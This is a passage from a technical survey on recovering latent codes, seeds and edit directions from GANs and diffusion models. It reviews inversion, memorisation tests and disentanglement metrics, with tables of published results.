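Chai and colleagues conclude that the generator's code is already "compositional", meaning that it represents objects and their properties separately. They base this partly on a test of whether one part of a face can change without the others. They took a face, replaced one part with the same part from 20 other faces, regenerated each version, and measured how much the pixels outside the replaced part varied. They repeated this 100 times. Lower numbers mean that replacing the part changed the rest of the face less. The average also includes eyes and ears.

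| Replaced part | ProGAN | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.167 | 0.148 |
| Hair | 0.170 | 0.140 |
| Skin | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| Mouth | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| Nose | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| Average | 0.093 | 0.105 |

StyleGAN2 did better than ProGAN on background and hair and clearly worse on skin. Chai and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 handles lighting better, and lighting affects both the skin and the rest of the picture. That is plausible, but the recovery networks and training data also differed. The ProGAN network had 18 layers and predicted z, while the StyleGAN2 network had 34 layers, predicted a separate vector for each layer of the generator, and had an extra loss for preserving the person's identity. The two generators were also trained on different sets of faces. Any of these differences could account for the 0.012 difference in the average. Comparing parts within a single generator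 is more informative, although a small part such as the nose probably leaks less partly because replacing it changes fewer pixels.

### The recovery network's share

Chai and colleagues also passed normal generated images through the recovery network and back through the generator, then compared the collages with these re-encoded images to account for the recovery network's ordinary errors. For StyleGAN2's faces, re-encoding alone raised the FID from 2.9 to 6.3, so ordinary errors explain only a small part of the rise to 24.1.

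Re-encoding ProGAN's living rooms made them more realistic, lowering the FID from 13.2 to 10.5. The generator did not change, so the recovery network must have picked codes that give better images than random codes do. Comparing collages with re-encoded images removes this effect only to the extent that it is the same for both. Collages are unlike anything in the network's training, and the network may correct them much more strongly than it does normal images.

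Chai and colleagues separated the two contributions more directly by keeping the generator and replacing the recovery network with a search. They tested this on 200 church collages made from real photographs. In the table, pixel error measures how much the pictures differ from the visible parts of the collages, and higher density means the pictures are closer to real photographs.

| Generator | How the code was found | Pixel error | Density | Seconds per image |
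|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | Search | 0.23 | 1.04 | 189 |
| ProGAN | Recovery network | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| ProGAN | Network, then search | 0.23 | 0.88 | 67 |
| StyleGAN2 | Search | 0.13 | 0.50 | 369 |
| StyleGAN2 | Recovery network | 0.36 | 1.86 | 0.03 |
| StyleGAN2 | Network, then search | 0.15 | 0.38 | 177 |

With ProGAN, the search gave pictures that were closer to the collage and more realistic, so the realism comes from the generator. A likely reason is that ProGAN rescales every code to a standard length and all directions are equally probable, so random sampling could also have produced any code the search finds. With StyleGAN2, realism fell sharply without the recovery network, and also when a search refined the network's answer. Much of the coherence of StyleGAN2's churches therefore comes from the recovery network.

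Even for ProGAN, the collages don't show how the code is organised, or whether separate parts of it stand for separate objects. If someone rotated the code and applied the reverse rotation to the recovery network's output, every picture and score above would stay the same. The experiment does show that the generator can produce many new combinations of parts when given the right codes.

One demonstration comes closer to testing the code itself. Chai and colleagues pasted a round tower onto one church and calculated how the recovered code changed. When they added that change to the code of a second church, it also got a round tower. This is evidence that the code has a regular structure like the one Radford and colleagues found with their averaged faces, though the examples were selected. An untrained generator with its own recovery network would be a useful baseline for all these results.

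### Matching the image without matching the code

The pixel and perceptual terms in the loss also make this a less direct test of code recovery, because they reward any code that produces the right image. Removing the code term hardly affected the reconstructed church images, so their quality is weak evidence that the network recovered the original codes.

Two images can look the same even when their codes differ greatly. *Towards Recovery of Conditional Vectors from Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that during a search, two images can become visually indistinguishable long before their codes are almost identical. To test code recovery directly, an experimenter would train the network on the code term alone, or at least measure the error between true and recovered codes on new images.

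Mixed losses remain common because most researchers want good reconstructions. *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* (2025) trains an encoder for a GAN with a pixel term on real images and a code term on generated ones. The pixel term is useful because a real image has no true code to compare the encoder's output with. But this term trains the encoder to find a good substitute for a code, which is a different task from recovering one.

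### Codes that StyleGAN never samples

Substitute codes are a particular problem with StyleGAN. StyleGAN normally computes a vector w from z and feeds that same vector to every layer. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) searched for codes that reproduce given photographs and got poor results with a single w. They then allowed a different vector for each of the 18 layers and called this larger set of codes W+.

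With W+, a generator trained only on human faces could reproduce cats, dogs, cars and paintings, but this doesn't mean that it had learned to encode cars. Codes for faces lay about 31 units from the average face code, compared with 71 for cats, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. When Abdal and colleagues blended the codes of two images from different classes, outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate pictures. They suggest that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later layers paint over it.

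They also ran the search on a face with its nose removed, and the result had no nose either. The search was set up to match the blank area too, so this alone is not a fair comparison with a network that ignores covered pixels. But Chai and colleagues ran the same method on face collages and found that it did not fill the gaps realistically. Its density was 0.20, compared with 1.21 for their StyleGAN2 recovery network, so a StyleGAN generator with a free choice of W+ codes does not complete a face by itself.

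In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) distinguished two ways in which a W+ code can be abnormal. The vectors can differ from layer to layer, and individual vectors can be ones that StyleGAN would never compute from any z. To show the consequence, they took a generated image of a car, whose true code they knew, and inverted it into W+. The recovered code produced a car that looked almost the same, but when they applied identical edits to both codes, the original gave clean new cars and the recovered one gave warped cars.

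One encoder predicts a single vector plus an offset for each layer. Training lets the offsets grow only gradually, and a discriminator pushes each vector towards those that StyleGAN computes itself. This makes reconstructions slightly less accurate but edits work better. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) describes the same trade-off between accuracy and ease of editing. *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) still uses W+ for StyleGAN2 because finding a z or a single w is difficult.

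The recovery networks that Chai and colleagues trained for StyleGAN2 are a milder case. Their training images came from codes with different vectors at different layers, so each image had a true W+ code. But StyleGAN2 does not normally combine vectors this way, so even perfect recovery of these codes would partly concern images it does not ordinarily produce. A stricter test would generate images from a single w and check that the recovered vectors agree with each other and with that w.

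### Exact recovery by search

For small generators, a search can recover the original code almost perfectly. Lipton and Tripathi (2017), in *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a GAN whose code has 100 numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They generated images from 1,000 codes and searched for each code by gradient descent, with 100,000 steps per image. Plain gradient descent brought the average squared error per number below 0.0001 for 98 per cent of the codes. When a number left the allowed range, resetting it to −1 or 1 helped only slightly, because some numbers got stuck there. Replacing it with a new random value raised the success rate to 100 per cent.

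The lower bound on mutual information holds for any method of estimating the code, including a search. With a bell curve of variance 0.0001 around each estimate, an error this small guarantees at least 5.6 bits per number, or 560 bits for the whole code. A trained recovery network normally has a larger error, so it gives a lower bound, even though the images contain the same information.

A search can also be repeated from different starting points to test whether several codes give the same image. Lipton and Tripathi ran 1,000 searches for an image the generator had not produced. The average distance between the recovered codes was 0.00005 on their scale, compared with 0.08 between random codes. Creswell and Bharath had worried that one image might correspond to many codes. This result suggests that this image did not, but it is far from proof that the generator is injective. A trained network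 can't provide this evidence, because it returns one code per image even if other codes would fit.

A search for the latent code uses the generator's weights at every step, whereas a recovery network learns only from examples of images and their codes. If the generator encrypted its code, the key would be in the weights, where only the search could use it. So exact recovery by search shows that the information is in the image, but not that anyone could learn to read it without the weights.

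The method is less reliable on larger generators. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested it on a 15-layer ProGAN for churches, using images the generator had made itself. A search recovered neither the codes nor the images accurately. A recovery network trained in the ordinary way did slightly better, and starting a search from its output helped only a little more.

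Recovery can also fail for reasons other than the generator's depth. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) used a faster search algorithm and found a plausible match for 95 per cent of the images from a ProGAN trained on faces, but could not exactly reproduce any from a ProGAN trained on bedrooms. They suspect that a search for the bedroom generator's codes has many more places to get stuck. For another face generator, ten restarts per image raised the success rate from 67 to 96 per cent, so most of those failures came from unlucky starting points.

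### Objects missing from the reconstructions

A real photograph may have no code that reproduces it, as *Correction by Projection* (2018) points out. Researchers have used this to look for things a generator can't draw. If a photograph shows shoelaces but the picture made from its best code doesn't, the generator may be unable to draw them.

Creswell and Bharath compared generators in this way in a 2018 version of their study. For photographs of celebrities outside the training set, the average squared pixel error was 0.118 for an ordinary GAN, 0.109 for one trained with added noise, and 0.042 for a Wasserstein GAN, which uses a different training loss. The ranking was the same for shoes and handwritten characters. Reconstructions of red shoes lacked laces, and none of the three face generators could reproduce a face in profile.

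Webster and colleagues argue against using a trained encoder to recover latent codes, because the encoder may overfit and make the generator look worse than it is. A search avoids that problem, but it can get stuck, so a high error could be due to either the generator or the search. Running the same search on generated images helps to distinguish the two causes. For a small GAN trained on faces, they report a median error of 0.004 on its own images and 0.050 on unseen photographs. The search clearly works on that generator, so most of the error on photographs is probably due to the generator's inability to reproduce them.

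Bau and colleagues made the most careful study of such omissions. Before inverting any images, they ran a segmentation program on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images and compared how much area each kind of object covered. Their church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, a summary score of the difference between generated and real images was 428 for an older GAN, 85 for ProGAN and 23 for StyleGAN, compared with about 6 between two samples of real images.

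They needed an accurate inversion to find out what happens to a missing object in a particular scene, but inverting the whole of ProGAN had failed, so they inverted only its later layers. In normal use, these layers receive activations that the early layers compute from z. Given suitable activations, the later layers can produce anything the whole generator can. So if no activations make the later layers produce a person, no z will make the whole generator produce one.

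The procedure first trains a small network for each layer to recover the layer's input from its output. Chaining these networks gives a first estimate of z. A search then makes small changes to the activations of the early layers until the picture matches the photograph as closely as possible. On generated images, the recovered activations and pixels correlated with the true ones at more than 0.99.

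When reconstructing photographs, the generator left out large human figures and fences rather than drawing them badly, and filled their place with plausible background. The bedroom generator reconstructed a dining table with a white cloth as something like a bed with a white sheet.

This is good evidence of omission, but not proof. The search penalises large changes to the activations, so it could miss unusual activations that would produce a person. It may also be less accurate on photographs that the generator can't reproduce than on generated images. But the object counts, which don't depend on inversion, also suggest omission. A successful reconstruction wouldn't show that the whole generator can produce an image, since the later layers may be able to draw things that the whole generator can't.

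An ordinary recovery network could not support this conclusion, because when its reconstruction lacks a person, the network may have produced a poor code. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for omissions in another way, by comparing how often concepts appear in natural images and in the output of four popular generators. It finds the concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an image's internal representation into many separate features. Like the object counts, this method needs no latent code.

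### Memorised training images

A search can also test whether a generator has memorised its training images. Webster and colleagues searched for the code that best reproduced each of many photographs, both from the training set and from outside it. If the generator reproduces the training photographs much more accurately than the others, it has memorised something about them.

For a ProGAN trained on 26,000 faces, the median errors were 0.0331 on training photographs and 0.0339 on new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was much larger for Generative Latent Optimization (GLO), which assigns a fixed random code to each training image and trains the generator to reproduce the image from it. With 128 training images, GLO's error was 0.001 on those images and 0.033 on new ones. FID, the usual measure of image quality, did not detect this memorisation.

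Webster and colleagues detected memorisation in models trained to reconstruct their training images, but not in pure GANs. The number of training images explains much of this contrast. GLO's advantage on training faces shrank to 17 per cent with 8,192 images and was no longer detectable with 26,000, the number used for the face GANs. The researchers could not train good GANs on a few hundred images, so they could not compare GANs with GLO at the training-set sizes where GLO memorised most.

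They also found memorisation in CycleGAN and in a GAN combined with an autoencoder. For these models they used the networks that had learned to encode the training images, rather than searching for codes. Those networks may themselves have memorised the images, which is the risk that Creswell and Bharath described. Searching for the generator's codes would avoid this risk. A recovery network trained only on generated images would also avoid it, but its errors might hide a small difference between training and new photographs.

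The test can also miss memorisation of a single object. Webster and colleagues mention a GAN trained on pictures of towers whose output included a clearly recognisable Eiffel Tower.

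## Predicting which latent variable was changed

A network can be trained to identify which latent variable was changed between two images, instead of recovering a whole code. To make each pair, the experimenter draws a code and generates an image, then changes one variable and generates a second image. The pairs again need no manual labeling, because the experimenter chose which variable to change.

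The network can identify the changed variable with very little information about the code. With 120 variables, the identity of the changed one provides at most log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, and the network does not need to estimate any variable's value. It only needs each variable to change images in its own way, so a high score shows that the variables' effects are separable. The network may be unable to recover either code, even though recovering both exactly would be enough to find the changed variable by subtraction.

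A network can tell which latent variable was changed even when the variables don't have simple effects. For example, each of the two variables of the rotated disc generator changes both size and brightness, but a network could easily tell them apart.

Lin and colleagues added a network to InfoGAN that predicts which latent variable two images share, rather than which one was changed. *iCaps* (2020), an interpretable image classifier, returns to changing a single variable, because people usually inspect codes that way.

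### Learned directions

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, applied the idea to frozen GANs. They shifted the code along directions instead of changing its own variables. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the code, and a multiple of it is added to the code. A random direction usually changes several properties of the image at once, so they trained the directions too.

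At each training step, the procedure draws a code z from a normal distribution, one of K directions, and a shift ε between −6 and 6. Shifts smaller than 0.5 barely affect the image, so the procedure enlarges them to 0.5. The generator makes one image from z and another from z + εaₖ, where aₖ is the chosen direction. The recovery network, which Voynov and Babenko call the reconstructor, receives both images. It outputs a probability q for each direction and an estimate ε̂ of the shift. The loss is

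L = −log q(k | x₁, x₂) + 0.25 |ε − ε̂|

Training adjusts the reconstructor and the directions together to reduce this loss, while the generator stays fixed. The method therefore lies between joint training and the study of a frozen generator. In a generator of handwritten digits, one direction at first changed several properties, including which digit appeared. After 100,000 steps, it mainly changed stroke thickness.

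### Accuracy and human ratings

Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision rated the directions. For each direction, a rater looked at images from ten random codes as the shift went from −8 to 8. The rater gave the direction a 1 if it affected all the codes consistently and changed a single property that was easy to interpret, and a 0 otherwise. The interpretability score is the average over raters and directions.

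For comparison, Voynov and Babenko used random directions and the coordinate axes, each of which changes one number in the code. They kept these directions fixed and trained only the reconstructor. In the table, accuracy is the share of pairs for which the reconstructor predicted the right direction. BigGAN is a large generator trained on ImageNet.

| Generator | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: axes | Accuracy: learned | Interpretability: random | Interpretability: axes | Interpretability: learned |
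|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| BigGAN | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The two measures diverge most clearly on the anime faces. The reconstructor identified random directions with an accuracy of 0.85 and coordinate axes with 0.89, while guessing among 128 directions would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. By the lower bound on mutual information, an accuracy of 0.85 means the reconstructor recovered at least 5.3 of the 7 bits needed to identify the direction. Yet the raters found practically none of these directions interpretable, so the network could identify mixtures of changes that people couldn't describe.

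On celebrity faces, the reconstructor's accuracy was 0.90 with learned directions and 0.60 with random ones, but interpretability rose only from 0.29 to 0.30. On BigGAN, the reconstructor found the latent code's axes harder to identify than random directions, while people found them far easier to interpret. This is probably because BigGAN feeds different parts of its code to different layers, so its axes are not arbitrary. The interpretable axes mostly changed colour or texture, whereas most of the interpretable random directions changed geometry, always by zooming. The reconstructor therefore contributed less to the good results on BigGAN than it seems to have. The main evidence for the method comes from digits and anime faces, where learned directions were much more interpretable than axes or random directions.

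Accuracy also depends on how many directions there are to choose from. When Voynov and Babenko raised the number for BigGAN from 15 to 120, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.85, while interpretability rose from 0.30 to 0.69. They argue that 15 directions are easy to tell apart even if each changes several things, so training does not push each one to change only one thing.

Accuracy fell partly because naming one direction out of 120 is harder than naming one out of 15. By the same bound, the image pairs carry at least 3.8 bits about the direction when there are 15 directions and 5.3 bits when there are 120. Measured in bits, then, separability rose along with interpretability. For digits, however, going from 16 to 128 directions raised the bound from 3.8 to 4.8 bits, while interpretability rose from 0.50 to 0.58 at 32 directions and then fell to 0.46. Larger sets also contain more duplicates,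 so the number of interpretable directions (83 of 120 for BigGAN) overstates the number of different properties found.

### Gaming the loss

The loss rewards any directions that the reconstructor can tell apart, and training produced some that destroy the image. In early trials, the directions' lengths were not limited and often grew very large. If the shift is much longer than a typical code, the original code hardly matters, and almost every image shifted in a given direction looks the same. The reconstructor can then identify the direction from that one image. Voynov and Babenko prevented this by giving every direction length 1. In some experiments, they also required the directions to be perpendicular.

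Some "collapse" directions map all images to a single one, even within the permitted range of shifts. The second term of the loss discourages them, because the reconstructor can't estimate the size of a shift if every shift produces the same image. When Voynov and Babenko removed this term for the digits generator, accuracy stayed at 0.88 but interpretability fell from 0.47 to 0.27. Too much weight on the term was also harmful. With a weight of 2 instead of 0.25, most directions had similar effects, such as zooming, and accuracy fell to 0.75 and interpretability to 0.25.

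The same problem appeared in a diffusion model. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) shifted activations in h-space, the narrowest layer of the denoising network, early in image generation. They used the same starting noise for both images, so their recovery network identifies a change inside the model rather than a change to its latent code.

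Zhang and colleagues could not limit the length of the shifts, because nobody knows which activations in h-space are normal. They first penalised pixel differences between the original and shifted images, but on digits, training still found shifts that turned every image into a fixed, meaningless pattern. They then added a discriminator that compares shifted images with unshifted ones, and trained the shifts to fool it. Image quality stayed close to that of the unmodified model. For celebrity faces, the FID rose from 15.8 to 16.7.

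Sixteen people rated these directions, two for each direction. Ranked by the network's accuracy, the four datasets come out in exactly the opposite order from their ranking by interpretability:

| Dataset | Directions | Accuracy | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 32 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Dogs | 256 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Celebrity faces | 256 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

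There are only four datasets, and they also differ in the number of directions and the complexity of the images, so they can't establish that accuracy harms interpretability. Zhang and colleagues argue that high accuracy implies that the directions control different attributes. That may be so, but people often couldn't name the attributes. The researchers also had no random directions for comparison, because random shifts in h-space produce abnormal images.

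### Carrying a split over to real images

Human ratings are slow, so Voynov and Babenko also devised a test that doesn't need them, called Direction Variation Naturalness. It checks whether the property that a direction changes also varies among real images.

For each direction, the test shifts many codes by 6 units forwards or backwards and labels each generated image with the sign of the shift. A small classifier learns to predict the sign from a single image, then sorts real images into the same two groups. A second classifier, trained from scratch on the sorted real images, predicts the signs for the generated ones. The score is this second classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.

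Suppose the direction makes digits thicker. The first classifier labels real digits as thick or thin, and the second learns thickness from those labels, so it does well on the generated digits. If the direction instead adds a texture that no real digit has, the first classifier labels the real digits more or less arbitrarily, and the second learns nothing useful.

As in the test of a Q-network on real speech, signals that only the generator produces don't raise this score. Learned directions scored higher than random ones on digits (0.95 against 0.87), celebrity faces (0.66 against 0.56) and anime faces (0.84 against 0.81). On BigGAN, both scored 0.71.

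The scores don't follow the human ratings closely. Random directions on anime faces scored 0.81, although the raters found none of them interpretable. BigGAN's axes had the lowest score of the three sets, 0.65, even though the raters found most of them interpretable. The second classifier only has to match the first, so a direction that mixes brightness, pose and hair colour can score well if real images vary in the same way. Voynov and Babenko sorted directions by score, then inspected them by hand, which took one person about ten minutes for 128 directions.

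They found one direction in BigGAN that turns the background white and leaves the main object alone, and used it for a more demanding test on real photographs. They marked the white pixels of shifted images as background, trained a network on these automatic labels, and ran it on a standard set of photographs in which people had outlined the main object. The average error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, competitive with other methods that learned without human outlines. For this direction, that is much better evidence than reconstructor accuracy, because people named the effect first and the test on photographs then supported the name. However, on pictures of coral reefs, which have no obvious foreground, the direction blanks the whole image.

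### The variation predictability metric

Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor for digits was trained on 12.8 million image pairs, enough to learn very complicated differences between directions. Zhu and colleagues instead asked how well a network can identify the changed variable after only a few examples. A handful of paired faces is enough if the variable controls only a person's fringe, but the network needs many more if the variable changes fringe, smile and lighting in a way that depends on the rest of the code.

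The variation predictability metric scores a trained generator using 10,000 pairs of images. For each pair, the procedure picks one latent variable at random, and the generator makes images from two codes that differ only in that variable. The procedure then subtracts one image from the other, pixel by pixel. A second network learns to predict the variable from the difference image, training on only 1 per cent of the pairs for simple computer-drawn images, or 10 per cent for photographs of faces and renderings of chairs, where the codes have more variables. The score is this network's accuracy on the remaining pairs, averaged over three repetitions of the whole procedure.

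With 1 per cent of the data, the network has only 100 examples. Zhu and colleagues used difference images because they focus the network on what changed and made the scores agree better with existing metrics. The method needs no human labels or encoder, so it works on GANs.

To check the metric, they trained many VAEs on two sets of images whose true factors are known, and compared its scores with the FactorVAE score, which uses those factors. The correlation was 0.818 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered rooms with coloured objects, and 0.555 on the simpler shapes of dSprites. These are respectable figures for a metric that doesn't use the true factors. But the FactorVAE score is itself an imperfect measure of disentanglement. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) concluded that existing metrics don't reliably give disentangled codes high scores and entangled ones low scores.

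### Factors that the code leaves out

The correlation was weaker on dSprites because the two scores disagreed on some VAEs with a high β, the weight on the term that keeps the encoder's distribution close to the standard one. A high β limits how much information the code can hold, and these models tended to ignore shape and rotation while still keeping position and size clearly separate. Their FactorVAE scores were low because two factors were missing, but their variation predictability scores were high.

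The metric cannot detect this because every test pair comes from the generator, and the images in a pair differ only in ways the generator can produce. If the generator never rotates anything, no pair shows that rotation is missing. The correlation rises to 0.785 without the high-β models, but someone who needs a label-free metric doesn't have the true factors that would show which models to leave out.

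Metrics that use true factors can have the same weakness. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) introduced the FactorVAE score partly because an earlier metric gave a perfect score to a model that encoded position and size but not orientation.

Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023) introduce a label-free metric in *DAVA*. To compute it, they shuffle the values of each code variable between images and train a network to distinguish the resulting pictures from ordinary reconstructions. A model whose decoder always outputs the same picture gets a perfect score, and this happened with some of the models they trained. They suggest first discarding models that reconstruct images poorly and then ranking the rest. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, but the object counts that Bau and colleagues used could reveal whether it omits something.

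Estermann and Wattenhofer also object that variation predictability depends on the size of the code. If only a few variables change the image, the network has fewer plausible answers, and its accuracy is likely to be higher. The effect depends on whether the experimenter includes inactive variables in the test. Suppose 10 of 30 variables do nothing. If the test includes them, their difference images are blank and the network can only guess among the ten, so even a perfect network gets 70 per cent. If the experimenter removes them first, a perfect network can reach 100 per cent with the same generator.

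### Scores on celebrity faces

This matters for the metric's main use, comparing models on photographs, for which no true factors exist. Zhu and colleagues scored several models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. These included their own VPGAN, a GAN trained jointly with a network that predicts which variable was changed. VPGAN has a flat version, in which the whole code enters at the first layer, and a hierarchical version, in which different variables enter at different layers.

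| Model | Variation predictability (per cent) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 12.9 | 20.4 |
| InfoGAN (weight 0.001) | 34.5 | 24.1 |
| InfoGAN (weight 0.01) | 25.3 | 43.3 |
| VPGAN, flat | 64.5 | 32.8 |
| VPGAN, hierarchical | 70.3 | 56.9 |
| FactorVAE | 75.0 | 73.9 |

VPGAN is trained on the task that the metric tests, which explains part of its lead over the other GANs. Pictures of the codes' effects provide some independent evidence for its lead. InfoGAN mixed head direction with smiling, whereas VPGAN kept them separate, and VPGAN's variables covered ten recognisable properties to InfoGAN's eight. FactorVAE, a VAE trained to make its code variables independent, scored highest without training on the task. But its faces are blurred, and one of its variables mixed smiling with skin texture, which Zhu and colleagues considered less clean than VPGAN's result. The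 blurring may also raise FactorVAE's score by removing distracting fine detail from the difference images.

About a third of VPGAN's latent variables had no visible effect. Zhu and colleagues welcome this, because unneeded variables stay inactive instead of encoding mixtures of factors. But inactive variables can also lower the score, so the scores in the table don't measure disentanglement alone.

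Their experiments on computer-drawn images show more directly what happens when a model is trained on the task used to score it. They added the same objective to CascadeVAE, a VAE that was already well disentangled. On dSprites, the variation predictability score rose from 59.2 to 65.5 and the FactorVAE score from 91.3 to 91.7. On 3DShapes, the variation predictability score rose from 62.3 to 66.4 and the FactorVAE score from 94.7 to 95.6. Training on the task raised the score on that task much more than it improved the match with the true factors, although the FactorVAE scores had little room to rise.

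In *Where and What?* (2021), the same three researchers proposed another label-free score, which doesn't use a recovery network. It adds up how much the image changes, as measured by a vision network, while each variable moves through its range. The researchers expect this total to be small when each variable changes one simple thing, such as the colour of a wall.

### Later tests of learned directions

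In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) applied Voynov and Babenko's method to a GAN and a VAE trained on chest scans. They found the same eight effects in every setting, including rotation, breast size and position along the body. Position along the body is notable because the models were trained only on separate 2D slices.

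Schön and colleagues also compared two reconstructors. With 100 directions on the GAN, the larger one was more accurate (0.952 against 0.931), but the smaller one found more directions that were easy to interpret. A powerful network can presumably tell tangled directions apart, so the directions don't have to be simple for it to be accurate. They conclude that accuracy "only partially describes interpretability". Their labels came from one person without medical training, and they had no independent data to show when the reconstructor was overfitting.

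*LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) also looks for directions with separable effects, but it uses a contrastive loss instead of training a network to predict which direction was used. The loss favors directions that change the generator's internal features in similar ways whatever the starting code, and in different ways from other directions. The researchers learned directions on BigGAN's pictures of one kind of bird and found that some, such as zooming and background removal, also worked on other classes, including teapots and coats.

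*Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (Ren, Tao and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference on images with known factors, using a score called DCI that is 1 when every variable in a network's estimate carries information about only one true factor. On 3DShapes, Voynov and Babenko's directions scored 0.380 and Ren and colleagues' own contrastive method scored 0.708. Replacing only the contrastive loss in their system with a loss for predicting the direction and its shift lowered the score from 0.736 to 0.452, though that comparison used a single random seed and a system designed around the contrastive loss. The gap was smaller on real faces. For editing four facial attributes, Voynov and Babenko's directions scored 0.549, behind the contrastive method's 0.591 but ahead of three methods that calculate directions without training a recovery network.

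Ren and colleagues point out that many directions in a code have the same meaning, so any loss that forces directions apart wrongly penalizes some pairs, such as two directions that both make a face smile. Their system therefore looks for pairs with very similar effects and stops pushing them apart.

Work on diffusion models has moved further from the original task. *DiffEx* (2025) learns contrastive directions in the space of a separately trained encoder, to show which features of a cell affect a classifier's decision. *SliderSpace* (2025) trains small additions to the model's weights, each of which works as a slider for one kind of variation in the images for a prompt. *ELROND* (2026) generates different images from one prompt, calculates how the prompt's internal representation would have to change to turn one image into another, and looks for recurring patterns in those changes. A direction's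 meaning still has to be worked out after it is found, and *SCALEX* (2025) criticises several unsupervised methods for diffusion models because a person has to inspect the images and name each direction by hand, which limits how many directions can be studied.

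## Recovering seeds and prompts from diffusion and language models

In a text-to-image diffusion model, an integer seed fixes the starting noise, so a network can try to recover the seed from the finished picture. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, trained a classifier that does this almost perfectly. For language models, researchers try to recover the prompt, and a theorem from 2025 implies that a model's internal activations almost always determine it. In both cases, a very small trace of the input is enough to recover it, even if people wouldn't notice the input's effect.

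### One of 1,024 seeds

Xu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0, which removes noise over many steps, and SDXL Turbo, which needs only one. With each model, they generated images for 22,512 prompts, using every seed from 0 to 1,023 for each prompt. This produced about 46 million images in total. Because every prompt had the same seeds, an image's subject should give no clue to its seed.

They then trained a classifier to identify the seed from the image alone, with 9,000 images per seed for training and another 1,000 for testing. After six passes through the training data, it identified the right seed for 99.99 per cent of the test images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.96 per cent of those from SDXL Turbo. Guessing would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time (1 in 1,024), though the paper prints 0.01 per cent. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely seeds takes 10 bits, and by the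 lower bound on mutual information, these images carry at least 9.99 of them.

Those 10 bits are a small part of the code. The classifier was trained on 9,000 images from each seed it was later tested on, so it could learn how each of those noise arrays affects a picture. Given an image made with seed 1,024, which was not in its training set, it would name one of the seeds it knows. To recover an unseen code, a network would have to estimate the noise array itself, which has 65,536 numbers in the full-size SDXL model. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show how well that would work.

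### What the classifier may have used

Xu and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that most affected the classifier's answer, but the maps had no clear interpretation. They therefore looked for visible differences between seeds without using the classifier.

Seeds differed in image quality. When 10,000 Stable Diffusion 2.0 images from each seed were compared with 10,000 real photographs, the best seed had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97. The ranking was similar for a second set of 10,000 prompts, so it was not specific to the first set. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures, and others added borders, such as dark bars at the top and bottom. With SDXL Turbo, some seeds tended to produce a large white sky.

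Seeds also affected layout. The researchers combined 40 objects with 22 modifiers, as in "a red truck" and "a wooden truck", and measured each object's position, size and apparent distance. For a given seed and object, these measurements hardly changed with the modifier.

The starting noise therefore has visible effects, but the classifier need not depend on them. Several seeds share a tendency such as greyscale, so that tendency alone can't identify a seed, and tendencies have exceptions. Layout and style together might narrow the choice to a few seeds, but the classifier made about one mistake in 10,000 images, which suggests that it also used something more specific to each noise array.

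In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) identified seeds by comparing candidate noise directly with the image's latent representation, the compressed version of the picture that the model works on. The method needs no trained classifier, and they report that it succeeded for about 95 per cent of the images in a large collection from a public website.

A direct comparison can work even if very little of the noise survives, because the arrays are so long. Suppose the noise has 16,384 numbers. An unrelated noise array correlates with an image at about 0.008 in either direction by chance, and the largest of 1,023 such correlations will rarely exceed 0.03. If the image correlates at 0.05 with its own starting noise, the noise accounts for only 0.25 per cent of the variation in the image, but comparing the image with all 1,024 arrays still identifies the right one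 practically every time. A classifier trained on 9,000 examples per seed could learn to make much the same comparison.

A trace like this would differ in origin from the signals in CycleGAN's maps. Stable Diffusion's training objective did not reward making the seed recoverable, so the trace would be a by-product of how the model turns noise into a picture. A person might still be unable to see it in the picture.

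### Running a diffusion model backwards

Xu and colleagues also switched seeds partway through generation and saw no effect on the picture. They concluded that the initial noise matters far more than noise added later. But they used a sampler called DDIM, which in its standard form adds no noise after the start, so in that form switching seeds could not have changed the picture.

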